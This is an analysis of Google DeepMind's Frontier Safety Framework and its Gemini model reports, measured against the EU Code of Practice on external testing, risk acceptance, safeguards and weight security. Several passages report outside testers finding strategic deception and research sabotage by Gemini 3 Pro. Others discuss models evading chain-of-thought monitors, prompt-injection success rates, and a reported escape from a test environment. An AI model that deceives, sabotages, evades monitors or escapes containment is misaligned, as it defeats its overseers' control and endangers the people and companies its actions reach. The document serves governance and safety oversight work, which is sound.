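Google ran its cyber, manipulation and ML R&D evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro itself. Because a company that tests its own product has an interest in good results, the Code requires providers to have independent evaluators test a model before its release and to give independent evaluators access to it afterwards. Google promises much less in the FSF. Before release, at least, it has done more than it promised, but its account of the testing omits who the testers were and what access they had.

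### What the Code requires before release

Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's Code of Practice requires qualified independent evaluators to test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to the provider's own tests. Their evaluations must meet the same standards of rigour and elicitation as the provider's. To qualify, evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and appropriate information security. They must also agree to protect any commercially confidential information they need to see.

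The provider must give these evaluators the same kinds of support as its own teams. Depending on the test, this can include the model's chains of thought (its written reasoning) and internal activations, the system prompt, relevant training data, earlier test results and engineering help. The example of 20 business days for testing and the rules on computing power and model versions with fewer safeguards also apply to external evaluators. A week of testing the public chatbot would therefore normally be insufficient, even for experts.

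A provider does not need an outside evaluator for a risk in two cases. The first is when the model is similarly safe or safer with regard to that risk. The second is when the provider searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

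Neither exception would help Google much with Gemini 4 Argon. The first allows only minor gains in capability, which is hard to reconcile with the significant step up that Google reports in the summary thezvi reproduces. Google might still claim it for harmful manipulation, where it names no threshold that Argon may be approaching. The search exception is no easier to claim, since Google found outside testers in every domain for Gemini 3 Pro. It would be most plausible for a subject like nuclear weapons, where much of the expertise is secret.

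### Outside experts "as needed"

Google writes in its Frontier Safety Framework that it may engage external parties "as needed", and elsewhere limits outside involvement to cases where it is appropriate. The GovAI reviewer at frontierrisk objects that Google doesn't explain when or how outside experts would take part, what role they would have, or what information they would receive. The reviewer contrasts this with Anthropic, which has said it will seek external review of its Risk Reports under certain conditions.

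The criticism is fair, and Appendix 3.5 already covers most of the reviewer's questions. The comparison with Anthropic is less exact, because reviewing a risk report is not the same as testing a model. A reviewer can find a flaw in the company's reasoning but may have to trust its test results, whereas an evaluator can produce new results and may never see how the company used them. The Code requires testing, so a promise of review like Anthropic's would not by itself satisfy Appendix 3.5.

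The FSF's wording lets Google judge when its own work needs an outside check. That need will seem smallest when Google's own tests look reassuring, which is when an error would be most likely to go unnoticed. The flexible wording has some merit, because different risks call for different experts and "needed" could be read to include whatever the law requires. Still, the FSF alone supports no more than "partly covered" on this point.

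### What outsiders found in Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind had specialist groups evaluate Gemini 3 Pro, choosing them for their expertise and their experience in evaluating models. The groups defined their own methods, which ranged from structured evaluations to unstructured red teaming. Google then compared their findings with its own and considered them when deciding whether the model had reached a CCL.

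The table compares these tests with the Code's four specified risks. The last column shows only whether the tests addressed the right risk, not whether the testers were independent or had enough access.

| Specified systemic risk | What outsiders tested | What they found | Finding on scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Chemical and biological scenarios; a series of radiological and nuclear evaluations | Saved time for trained users but gave others little help; "moderate" potential for radiological and nuclear misuse | Covered |
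| Cyber offence | Realistic operations, loosely following standard descriptions of how attacks unfold | Faster than people at some tasks, such as basic reverse engineering; weaker on hard tasks | Covered |
| Harmful manipulation | About 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy | Few overtly harmful responses | Partly covered |
| Loss of control | Sabotage of AI research; deception of users and developers | Better at sabotage than earlier Gemini models, but inconsistent on complex tasks; a substantial tendency to deceive in limited circumstances | Covered |

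The tests for loss of control were probably the most informative. The testers put Gemini 3 Pro in situations where it could gain an advantage through deception or sabotage, including simulated AI research with nobody monitoring it. They found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Outside testing therefore supplied evidence about propensities, which the Code treats as part of risk but Google's thresholds leave out.

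External evaluators found the model's tendency to deceive, and Google's experts accepted that it might affect users in rare situations. They thought severe harm was very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness. That argument is reasonable, but it means Google relied on its own tests of those abilities to judge how much the external finding mattered.

The external evaluators tested an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, and Google relied on its check for capability changes to apply the results to the final version. That check is a good reason to reuse the cyber and CBRN results, but a weaker reason to reuse the deception results, because further training can change what a model tends to do without changing what it can do.

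The external tests match the Code's manipulation risk less well. The testers examined how the model responded to prompts on dangerous subjects, focusing on use by malicious actors. The Code focuses more on a model's power to persuade, particularly over a long conversation. A model could refuse every extremist request and still be highly persuasive about an ordinary election. Google measured persuasion in its own study with human participants but reports no equivalent external study.

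Google also describes the rate of harmful responses only as "low". If the rate were one in a thousand, 75,000 prompts would have produced 75 harmful responses, and how concerning those were would depend on what they contained.

In the chemical and biological tests, the testers found that the model's help was sometimes worse than no help for people with less training, because its answers lacked detail and novelty compared with open sources. This is reassuring if the user is a would-be attacker, but the same incomplete advice could contribute to the accidents that the Code also covers.

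Google found the outside results on CBRN, cyber and research sabotage consistent with its own. This agreement is reassuring if the outside testers had a real chance of finding something different. That is hard to judge because Google doesn't say in its summaries how long the tests lasted, what information the testers received or how free they were to publish. Google calls the results a baseline for anticipating how safety would improve as it added further mitigations, so the testers probably used a version without all the final safeguards, though it may still have had some refusal training.

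The summaries don't name the testers either. Zvi, on the thezvi blog, was disappointed by how little Google disclosed about outside testing of Gemini 3 Pro and did not understand why it withheld the names. Some testers may have wanted anonymity, particularly those working on weapons. But names would let readers look up each group's record and its ties to Google. A general list of partners would help less, unless it showed who ran each test.

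The overall finding for Gemini 3 Pro under Appendix 3.5 is "partly covered". Google used outside testers for all four risks, but its summaries do not show that the testers were independent or had adequate access and time.

### Outside testing of Argon

Google DeepMind's Argon report has one general section on independent external testing and one for each misuse domain, each only about a page long. A separate section covers work with "other third parties", which suggests that Google, like the Code, distinguishes independent testers from other outside help.

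These headings support a finding of at least "partly covered" for the three misuse risks. Loss of control is less clear. The headings under its CCL and TCL assessments do not mention outside testing, although Google could have included it elsewhere, such as in its alignment assessment. If there was none, Google did less outside testing than for Gemini 3 Pro in the domain where its outside testers had found the most troubling behaviour. Omitting it would be a poor choice because Argon is more aware of being evaluated, and a model that has learned to recognise its developer's tests may not recognise an outsider's.

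### Who counts as independent

Under the Code's glossary, an independent evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, its subsidiaries or its associates. The evaluator must also reach conclusions free from the company's control. Contracts and conflict-of-interest policies should protect that freedom.

Read strictly, "no financial dependence" would exclude anyone Google pays. That reading is probably too strict, because the Code requires companies to provide evaluators with resources, and contractual safeguards would make little sense if contracts were forbidden. A more workable test is whether the evaluator could afford to lose Google as a client. A security firm that earned 3 percent of its revenue from Google could, but a start-up that earned 80 percent would, like an auditor paid by the company it audits, have a reason to soften bad news even if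 its contract guaranteed its independence.

Some people who work outside Google do not count as independent evaluators because they depend on Google operationally. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted at MIT, reports that Google says "external raters" help to red-team the Gemini app but does not name them. Raters who only followed Google's instructions would not be independent, whoever employed them. The partner that helped write Google's cyber challenges would not count either, since Google ran the tests and judged the results.

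Panoplia Laboratories is a harder case. It ran a randomised trial of whether AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped novices with laboratory work in a biological threat scenario. The comparison group had only the internet. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google helped to found, coordinated the trial and paid part of the cost. Whether that made Panoplia financially dependent depends on how much of its income came from the Forum or its members. Either way, the trial is useful evidence because it measured physical work instead of answers to questions. But it tested an older Gemini model, so it could not replace an outside evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro.

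Government institutes meet the definition more easily because they do not depend on Google for funding. They can also be well qualified. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, has evaluated frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The Code's definition concerns dependence on the company, not impartiality in general, so an institute could qualify even if its government badly wanted the country's AI companies to succeed.

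The US government may have evaluated Argon before its release. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model* quotes Google as being "actively engaged" in the government's voluntary process for access to models before release. Taking part would count towards Appendix 3.5 only if officials evaluated the model to the Code's standards, and only for the risks they covered. A national security agency might test for cyberattacks and biological weapons but not for manipulation.

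The timing could also be a problem. Google described the process as continuing on 30 September, when it was already giving Argon to its first outside users. If that release placed the model on the EU market, any evaluation Google needed for Appendix 3.5 had to be finished by then.

### Access after release

Measure 3.5 requires companies to keep gathering evidence about a model once it is on the market. To help with this, they must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, for each systemic risk, to the most capable version on the market, its chains of thought where available, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The only exception is for similarly safe or safer models. A failed search for evaluators does not excuse a company from this duty.

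The company must publish criteria for assessing applications from evaluators. It can set different criteria, numbers of evaluators and security rules for each kind of access. For example, it could let fifty research groups test the public version and only three test the version without safeguards.

Evaluators also get protection from legal and technical retaliation, both for testing and for publishing what they find. A researcher who keeps asking a model about dangerous pathogens looks much like an attacker to an automated monitor, and could easily lose an account. The protection lasts as long as evaluators meet these conditions:

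- They do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission.
- They do not intentionally access or use sensitive user data in violation of EU law, and they limit, protect and delete any they come across.
- They do not intentionally use their access in ways that pose a significant risk to public safety and security.
- They do not use their findings to threaten anyone.
- They follow the company's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

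Under that procedure, the company can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. It can ask for a longer delay only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the systemic risk. Appendix 3.5 sets no such deadline for tests before release, so what those testers can publish depends more on their agreements with the company.

Google says it chose testers for Gemini 3 Pro for their "domain expertise and experience". That explains a past choice and could be a starting point for published criteria, but it doesn't cover how a university laboratory would apply, what security it would need or which version it could test. The finding for Measure 3.5 is "not visible", based on the FSF and the Gemini 3 Pro report. Google may have published its criteria elsewhere, since the Code does not require them to appear in either document.

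Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reports that Google's Fairwind programme gives trusted defenders Argon without its cyber guardrails. This provides part of what independent external evaluation requires. The programme doesn't meet Measure 3.5 by itself, because its members get the model to defend systems, not to evaluate it independently. Removing the cyber guardrails would also be little help to someone studying biological risks. Still, if Google can safely give a less restricted model to vetted defenders, it should be able to do the same for a few vetted evaluators.

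### Security, secrecy and time

The strongest reason for caution about outside testing is security. Each additional person with deep access to an unreleased model adds to the risk of theft, and a version without safeguards could be dangerous if misused. The Code deals with this mainly by controlling access. Companies must weigh the security risks of deeper access and protect the evaluations accordingly. The Code's safeguards for model parameters against insider threats still apply when companies provide access before release. After release, companies can let evaluators work through an API, on the company's premises or on hardware it supplies, none of which requires giving them a copy of the weights.

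Google also has trade secrets to protect. Chains of thought, system prompts and training data could help a competitor. The Code requires pre-release evaluators who need such information to sign confidentiality agreements, and the AI Act's confidentiality rules cover whatever the company then sends to the AI Office. These protections should be enough for most purposes, though a company could still abuse them by labelling an embarrassing result confidential.

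Time is a more practical concern, because a 20-day public call followed by a 20-day test would take eight working weeks, and Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro only about three months after Gemini 3 Pro. But a company can search for evaluators long before a model is ready, and with standing agreements it wouldn't need a new search for each release. It can also let outside evaluators start testing an earlier version, as Google did, provided that someone checks the final version for changes in behaviour as well as capability.

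Evaluators need confidentiality too, because test questions lose much of their value once a developer can train on them. The Code requires companies to get express permission before they store or analyse an evaluator's inputs and outputs from pre-release tests. After release, companies may use the results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and they need permission to train on the inputs or outputs.

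The rule on storage can conflict with security monitoring. A company would most want to log every prompt when an outsider is using an unreleased model with few safeguards, which is also when the evaluator has most reason to keep the questions private. The Code leaves the company and the evaluator to agree on a solution. For example, an evaluator could let a security team with no role in training log the prompts, provided the records are deleted by a set date. But if Google made unrestricted logging a condition of access, few evaluators could refuse.

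## Safety measures and the decision to proceed

Commitment 4 of the Code allows a signatory to keep developing, selling or using a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable, and Commitment 5 requires the safeguards that make them acceptable. The decision rules in Google's FSF make it fairly clear when Google must look more closely at a model, but not what would lead Google not to proceed.

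### Google's decision, step by step

Google DeepMind starts from the model's inherent risk and applies a different rule depending on which capability levels the model has reached.

1. If the model has reached no CCL or TCL, Google accepts the risk, and development and release can both go ahead.
2. If the model has reached a misuse level (CBRN, cyber or harmful manipulation), Google must judge, before any external release, that its safeguards have made the residual risk acceptable. It considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, what other public models can do and how well protected they are, and the record of related incidents.
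3. If the model has reached an ML R&D CCL, Google must find the residual risk of severe harm acceptable before external release and before high-risk internal deployment. The latter means use by employees for work that could enable severe threats, such as automating ML R&D or building internal security infrastructure. The model's propensities count under this rule.
4. If the model has reached the stealth and situational awareness TCL, the same two kinds of deployment require an acceptable residual risk of significant harm. Alternatively, Google can conclude that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make such harm a material risk.

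Google also requires adequate security for the weights of any model that has reached a critical capability level, including during development and internal use.

These rules list what Google will consider but set no standard for the result. In the final review before a release, Google deems its safeguards adequate if they have reduced the added likelihood of harm "to an acceptable level", but it doesn't define that level. Measure 4.1 requires a signatory to describe how it uses its tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and to justify that method. Google's justification for models below every level is that they lack the capabilities to contribute much to serious harm. For models above a level, it gives only considerations to weigh. The finding for acceptance criteria is "partly covered".

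The alternative in the stealth rule is especially weak because Google would be relying on the model's apparent propensities when they are hardest to measure. A model at that level is by definition good at working out its own circumstances, so its good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

The Code is also more specific than the FSF about what happens after a bad result. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory that finds a risk unacceptable, or foresees that it soon will be, must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, then add mitigations and assess the model again. Google commits not to release a model at a CCL or TCL until its internal governance has accepted the residual risk. After release, it may update the safeguards and its risk assessment, but the FSF does not mention withdrawing a model. Because Google runs Gemini on its own servers,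 it could easily withdraw the model, and committing to do so would be a small burden.

A Code Framework must also describe whether governments and other outsiders influence the decision, and by what process. In the FSF, Google says only that it may engage them where appropriate. It does not explain what it would do if, for example, officials in the US government's voluntary pre-release process objected to a release.

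### Safeguards and safety cases

When a model reaches a critical capability level, Google repeatedly develops and tests safeguards. The results go into a residual risk assessment, which Google's governance function reviews before deployment.

If the model has reached a CCL, Google must add a safety case. For misuse, Google could argue that the safeguards are effective, that the release is small, or that attempts at this kind of misuse are rare. For ML R&D, it could argue that the safeguards are strong relative to the model's capabilities, or that the model has shown no tendency to cause harm.

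Google has published one detailed safety case, which argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, using a method from established safety engineering. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, with limited input from Google. They praised its clear structure and Google's decision to make the evaluations public. They also found that the safety case did not define severe harm, so they defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

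The reviewers could not tell whether Google had used the safety case to decide whether to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it only as research. A safety case supports Commitment 4 of the Code only if it informs that decision.

In its published case, Google argues that the model lacks the dangerous ability. Once a model reaches the CCL for a capability, Google can no longer use that argument for that capability and must instead show that its safeguards contain a capable model. This is harder to show because it depends on how attackers, or the model itself, will respond to the safeguards.

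### The safeguards around Argon

Gemini 4 Argon gives the best public picture of the safeguards Google uses in practice, which thezvi summarises from Google's safety report. Google filtered the training data and trained the model to behave safely. While the model is running, Google uses classifiers, probes of its internal workings and pattern-matching rules to detect dangerous requests and answers, and other monitors to check its chain of thought. Google also watches for misuse after launch and acts against offending accounts.

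Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon: protezioni contro usi illeciti del modello* describes three real-time layers of protection against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Google analyses each request and the conversation around it, uses internal components to catch harmful inputs that look harmless, and monitors the model's reasoning so that it can cut off a conversation that turns dangerous. When Argon works as an agent, a separate tool monitors its actions and reasoning and can block a violation before it happens.

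Argon's safeguards match many of the example mitigations in Measure 5.1 of the Code, including data filtering, monitoring of inputs and outputs, training to refuse, and staged access. Google therefore covers the Measure in the types of safeguard it uses for Argon, but the Code also requires safeguards to be robust enough under adversarial pressure. Appendix 3.3 requires a signatory to test its safeguards more thoroughly the more its decision depends on them. The decision on Argon depends heavily on them because Google cannot rule out that the model without mitigations is approaching three of its thresholds.

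Google DeepMind reports two kinds of test in the Argon report's chapter on misuse safeguards. Coverage evaluations, for cyber and CBRN, presumably check whether the safeguards catch the requests they should. Adversarial robustness tests examine how well the safeguards withstand jailbreaks. The robustness tests have sections for cyber and for chemical and biological harm, but none for radiological or nuclear harm. The chapter has no section on manipulation, which fits with the manipulation CCL not being among the thresholds Google thinks Argon may be approaching.

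A low failure rate can still leave considerable risk. Punto Informatico reports that in Google's tests, Argon followed malicious instructions hidden in web pages, code or emails 0.7 percent of the time. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Whether 0.7 percent is low enough depends on how many attempts Google expects and what a successful one could do.

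Appendix 3.3 also requires signatories to consider whether a safeguard will become less effective. Chain-of-thought monitoring is the obvious candidate. According to thezvi, Google calls it one of its most effective techniques and avoids training Argon directly against the monitors so that the model does not learn to hide its reasoning. Argon performs worse when it evades the monitors, but if a successor could evade them without that loss, Google would lose much of the protection.

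The finding for Appendix 3.3 is "partly covered". Google tests its safeguards under attack, but thezvi finds the published description of them vague and attributes this to trade secrecy. He also quotes the statement in Argon's model card that red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds". Google evidently has pass marks for at least some tests, and publishing a few would show what it considers acceptable.

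### What each tier calls for

Measure 1.1 requires a Code Framework to outline the safety and security mitigations a company would need to implement once a model reaches each tier. Google does this for security by recommending a level for every CCL. For misuse, it gives a single list for all capability levels, saying safeguards "may include" safety training, monitoring, account moderation, detecting and patching jailbreaks, user verification and bug bounties. The options are therefore the same for a model that could help with a small chemical attack as for one that could manipulate people at scale, and Google doesn't commit to any of them.

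The list for ML R&D and misalignment is just as open-ended and includes monitoring, auditing, alignment training, and limits on the model's tools and access. Google is slightly firmer about the stealth TCL. It says it will add further safeguards if it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable without them, and gives chain-of-thought monitoring as an example.

Google DeepMind says it can't always anticipate which mitigations will suit models beyond the current frontier, so it may choose them when a model reaches a critical capability level. That is a good reason not to fix technical details years ahead, but the Code asks only for a high-level description, and Google's experience with Argon would already allow it to write one for cyber. For example, it could commit to blocking ordinary users' requests for exploits, monitoring the model's reasoning, and giving the version without cyber guardrails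 only to vetted defenders. The finding is "partly covered".

Other companies have the same weakness. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve AI companies for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI risk management. The 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 percent, so a large part of the shortfall has causes other than immature science.

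The study came out in December 2025, before version 3.1 of the FSF, so its scores don't apply to the current text. The scores also measure companies' written commitments, not their conduct. Still, two of the study's general criticisms fit version 3.1 closely. Companies tend to promise to develop mitigations instead of specifying them in advance, and they use words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk they would tolerate. Barrett and colleagues made a similar complaint about Google's safety case, but the two reviews are not fully independent because Henry Papadatos of SaferAI worked on both.

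Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing each risk threshold with a safeguard threshold. If a model reaches a certain capability, its safeguards must reach a certain measured strength, or the company pauses. For the cyber CCL, the safeguard threshold might require that skilled red-teamers fail to get a working exploit within a set number of hours. Google could adjust the number as it learned more, and outsiders would at least see when it did.

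### Room for error

Besides gaps in testing and later gains in capability, the safety margin under Measure 4.1 must allow for safeguards that attackers get around.

Google calls the gap between an alert threshold and its CCL a "safety buffer", but the buffer plays no part in the acceptance rules. A model that has passed an alert threshold but reached no CCL or TCL falls under the rule for models below every level, so Google deems its risk acceptable without a residual risk assessment. The alert leads to a response plan, but the FSF doesn't make release conditional on carrying it out. Google could turn the buffer into the kind of margin the Code requires by treating any model past an alert threshold as though it had reached the CCL.

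The CBRN TCL gives Google some warning that a model is heading towards severe harm. But TCLs have no alert thresholds, so Google has no comparable warning that a model is heading towards the significant harm the TCL describes. The "cannot rule out" wording of the stealth TCL does add a little caution.

Neither kind of level helps if the safeguards fail. Google's residual risk assessment "could take into account" that possibility, but doing so doesn't necessarily leave a safety margin for it. Suppose Google would accept safeguards that let through one dangerous request in 1,000. With a margin, it might require no more than one in 5,000 in its own tests, because attackers will find methods that its testers missed.

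The finding for the safety margin is "partly covered", although Google was more cautious with Argon than its rules require.

### Adding up the risks

The Code requires a signatory to judge the overall systemic risk as well as each risk separately. Google's acceptance rules deal with one domain at a time, and the FSF has no step for considering the domains together.

Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance per year of contributing to a disaster in each of Google's four domains, and that the four risks are independent. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is then about 3.9 percent (1 − 0.99^4). A company that accepted each risk because it was no higher than 1 percent would have accepted a total risk almost four times as large, without deciding whether that total was acceptable.

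The risks are unlikely to be fully independent, since one jailbreak might allow both cyber and biological misuse. If the four disasters could only happen together, the chance of at least one would stay at 1 percent, but any disaster would mean all four. The average number of disasters per year would be 0.04 whether or not the risks were correlated.

Barrett and colleagues also point out that separate categories for misuse, ML R&D and misalignment leave out risks that combine them, such as a person misusing a model that is also scheming. Google partly recognises this in the FSF, which treats ML R&D as a factor that can worsen several other risks. Its loss of control assessment for Argon also considered that domain as a whole, but not all four domains together.

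The finding for overall risk is "not visible". The overall risk need not be expressed as a number, which answers a possible objection from Google that adding up four highly uncertain estimates would be false precision. A page explaining which risks could occur together, which safeguards they share, and why the overall risk is still acceptable would probably be enough.

### Weaker safeguards elsewhere

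Under its misuse rule, Google may count weak safeguards on other companies' models in favour of releasing its own. The reasoning is that if a rival's public model is equally capable and has fewer protections, an attacker could use that one instead, so Google's release adds little risk.

A safeguard on Gemini doesn't stop an attack that a criminal can carry out just as easily with another model. In that case, strict safeguards would hurt legitimate researchers, who would face refusals while attackers went elsewhere.

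The Code's rule on safe reference models does not support this argument. A signatory can use another model as a reference only if it has enough visibility into that model's architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances and safeguards. The Code assumes such visibility for a signatory's own models and for models on which it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the parameters. Google would rarely have this for a competitor's closed model. The more basic problem is that a reference model must be safe, while Google's argument is strongest when the competitor's model is dangerous.

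Google can still use rival models as evidence of how much difference its own would make, since the reference-model rule only determines which models can skip certain duties. Measure 3.1 lists market analyses, including of what other models can do, among the methods for gathering information about a risk. A signatory must take the information it gathers into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

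That evidence may not be decisive, because Measure 4.1 concerns the risks "stemming from the model", and a dangerous rival doesn't obviously make those acceptable. For security, the drafters accepted a version of Google's argument by exempting models from Commitment 6 if they are less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download. Commitment 5, which covers safety mitigations, has no such exemption. This suggests that a rival's weak safeguards may inform Google's estimate of the risk but do not excuse it from providing adequate safeguards itself.

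A practical reason for the stricter reading is that, as Stelling and colleagues warn, companies that measure risk against their competitors could collectively weaken standards. Two companies with equally dangerous models could each cite the other's model to justify releasing with few protections, and each would be right that its own release added little risk. Google's thresholds avoid this problem by measuring misuse uplift against a world without generative AI, but its rule for accepting risk still allows comparison with competitors' models.

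A rival can also improve its safeguards or withdraw its model. Google's model might then be the easiest one to misuse, and the argument for releasing it would no longer hold. If Google relies on such a comparison, it should reassess its model when the rival model's safeguards or availability change. The FSF doesn't require that, and nothing public shows whether the comparison influenced the decision on Argon.

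### Models inside Google

Measure 4.2 covers development and use as well as release, and the Code's glossary defines use to include the signatory's own use. The table shows when Google's rules require it to find the residual risk acceptable.

| Level reached | Further development | Ordinary internal use | High-risk internal use | External release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse CCL or TCL | No | No | No | Yes |
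| ML R&D CCL | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stealth TCL | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Google's best defence of these exemptions is proportionality, which it calls central to deciding whether a mitigation has reduced a risk enough. A filter that stops strangers from getting help with a biological weapon achieves much less when the only users are Google employees. Google currently judges that background checks and access restrictions deal effectively with misuse by insiders. Stopping development would often make even less sense, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests is part of development.

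The Code also has a principle of proportionality, but it is narrower than Google DeepMind's. Under the Code's recitals, a company's assessment and mitigation effort should be proportionate to the systemic risk, so a smaller risk justifies a lighter process. Google DeepMind also refers to "balancing safety with innovation", which could justify accepting a larger risk because reducing it would cost too much. Supporting innovation is one of the Code's objectives, but Measure 4.2 has no exception for expensive safeguards.

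Internal use can also be widespread and cause harm. When Google announced Argon, thousands of its employees were already using it, according to InfoCom's *Η Google παρουσιάζει το νέο μοντέλο αιχμής, το Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Their work included moving code libraries to another programming language and finding ways to free memory in data centres. It's hard to say whether Google would class such work as high-risk, because the FSF gives only two examples of high-risk internal use. But a mistake in code that runs across Google's data centres could affect a great many people.

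Barrett and colleagues make this point with two accidents that involved no AI. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems in 2024, and a bad code deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. Both accidents required only privileged access to important systems and a failure of ordinary checks, not skill at deception. A model with such access could do similar damage by mistake, well before it reached the stealth TCL.

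Models can cause harm during testing, before any release. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* mentions a September report in The Wall Street Journal that Gemini models had escaped their testing environment and hacked three companies. Conditions on external release would not have prevented that harm, whatever capability levels the models had reached. Google says it applies mitigations throughout a model's life, including during development, but its acceptance rules make only the security condition binding at that stage.

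Whether EU law requires more before release depends on the AI Act's scope. The Code can't settle this because it is voluntary and can't extend that scope.

On a narrow reading, the Act regulates models only once they are on the EU market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before it is placed on the market. The Act also defines systemic risk partly by its impact on that market. The Code's timetable fits this reading because it ties the full assessment and the Model Report to market placement. The words "development" and "use" in Measure 4.2 would then apply to models already on the market, which companies continue to train and use.

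On a broad reading, a company that plans to sell a model has duties while still developing it. The European Commission's text cites recitals 114 and 115 of the Act for the principle that companies should manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before it is placed on the market. The light evaluations under Measure 1.2 also begin during development. Recital 97 of the Act supports the same reading. It would exempt some models used purely for internal processes, but it provides that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

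The broad reading seems stronger for a model like Argon, which Google was preparing to sell while thousands of employees used it. Using a model to move code libraries is ordinary business use more than research or testing, so Article 2(8) doesn't clearly cover it. The narrow reading is more persuasive for an experimental model that Google studies and never sells. But as a signatory, Google has accepted Measure 4.2, which mentions development and use without limiting either to the period after release. The finding is therefore "partly covered", and Google could comply fully with the Act and still fall short of the Code on this point.

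## Protecting model weights

Most of the safeguards around Gemini, including classifiers, monitors and account bans, work only while Google is running the model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without these safeguards. The copy would still have its refusal training, but the thief could undo that with further training. Google DeepMind gives this as its reason for securing the weights of models that reach a critical capability level.

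Stolen weights are also cheap to use. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would need only the model's architecture, which the weights might reveal, and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens (about 750 words). A developer such as Google can close a hijacked account but can't recall a stolen copy of the weights.

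### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees. It sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC) and defined a security level (SL) to match each one. A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop attackers in OC3. The table summarises the classes as reproduced in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

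| Class | Typical attackers | People | Time | Budget up to | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies; also insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | SL3 |
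| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | SL5 |

The figures for OC3 apply to outside groups. Insiders have far less money and expertise, but they already have access. RAND put both in OC3 because stopping either takes a similar investment, although the measures against them overlap only partly.

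Each level also has a benchmark, a list of measures expected of a system at that level. At SL2, the weights are only on servers in guarded data centres, never on laptops. At SL3, staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 adds isolated storage and hardware limits on how fast data can leave. These limits work because the weights are so large. Copying a two-terabyte model at one megabyte per second would take about 23 days, which gives defenders time to notice.

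### The attacker in the Code

Commitment 6 of the Code requires adequate cybersecurity for a model and its physical infrastructure throughout the model's life. Under Measure 6.1, a signatory sets a Security Goal that specifies which attackers its security must withstand. These must include non-state outside attackers, insiders, and any other attackers the signatory expects, given its models' current and probable future capabilities.

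The European Commission's text defines the outside attackers as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They have major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. OC3's definition of an outside group is almost word for word the same, but in dollars. Since OC3 also includes insiders, the Code's minimum closely resembles SL3.

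The Code's minimum is broader than SL3 in that it counts AI models, as well as people, as insiders. A model that copies its own weights out of the company is therefore an insider threat, and so is an accidental leak. The minimum rises if a company expects a foreign intelligence agency to want its model. The Security Goal must then cover that agency, which would probably require SL4 or higher.

Measure 6.2 requires security that meets the goal, including the measures in Appendix 4. The appendix overlaps only partly with the SL3 benchmark. It includes 802.1X, a standard for checking devices before they join a network, which RAND introduces at SL3. It also requires, "as appropriate", confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is using it and which RAND introduces only at SL4. It omits some SL3 measures, such as two independent layers of security. A company could therefore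 carry out everything in Appendix 4 and still fall short of the goal, if ten professionals with €1 million could get past its defences.

### Google's levels on the same scale

Version 3.0 of the FSF recommended security level 2 (SL2) for the three misuse CCLs, which was clearly below the Code's minimum. SL2 is designed to stop attackers with budgets of about $10,000, and RAND notes that it doesn't cover insiders, one of the biggest risks at that level.

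In version 3.1, Google DeepMind raised the recommended security level for the misuse CCLs to "Security Level 2+", a Google level that isn't on RAND's scale. The table gives the current recommendations and Google's reasons.

| CCL | Recommended level | Google's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift | 2+ | A theft could be highly damaging, but the people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be capable thieves |
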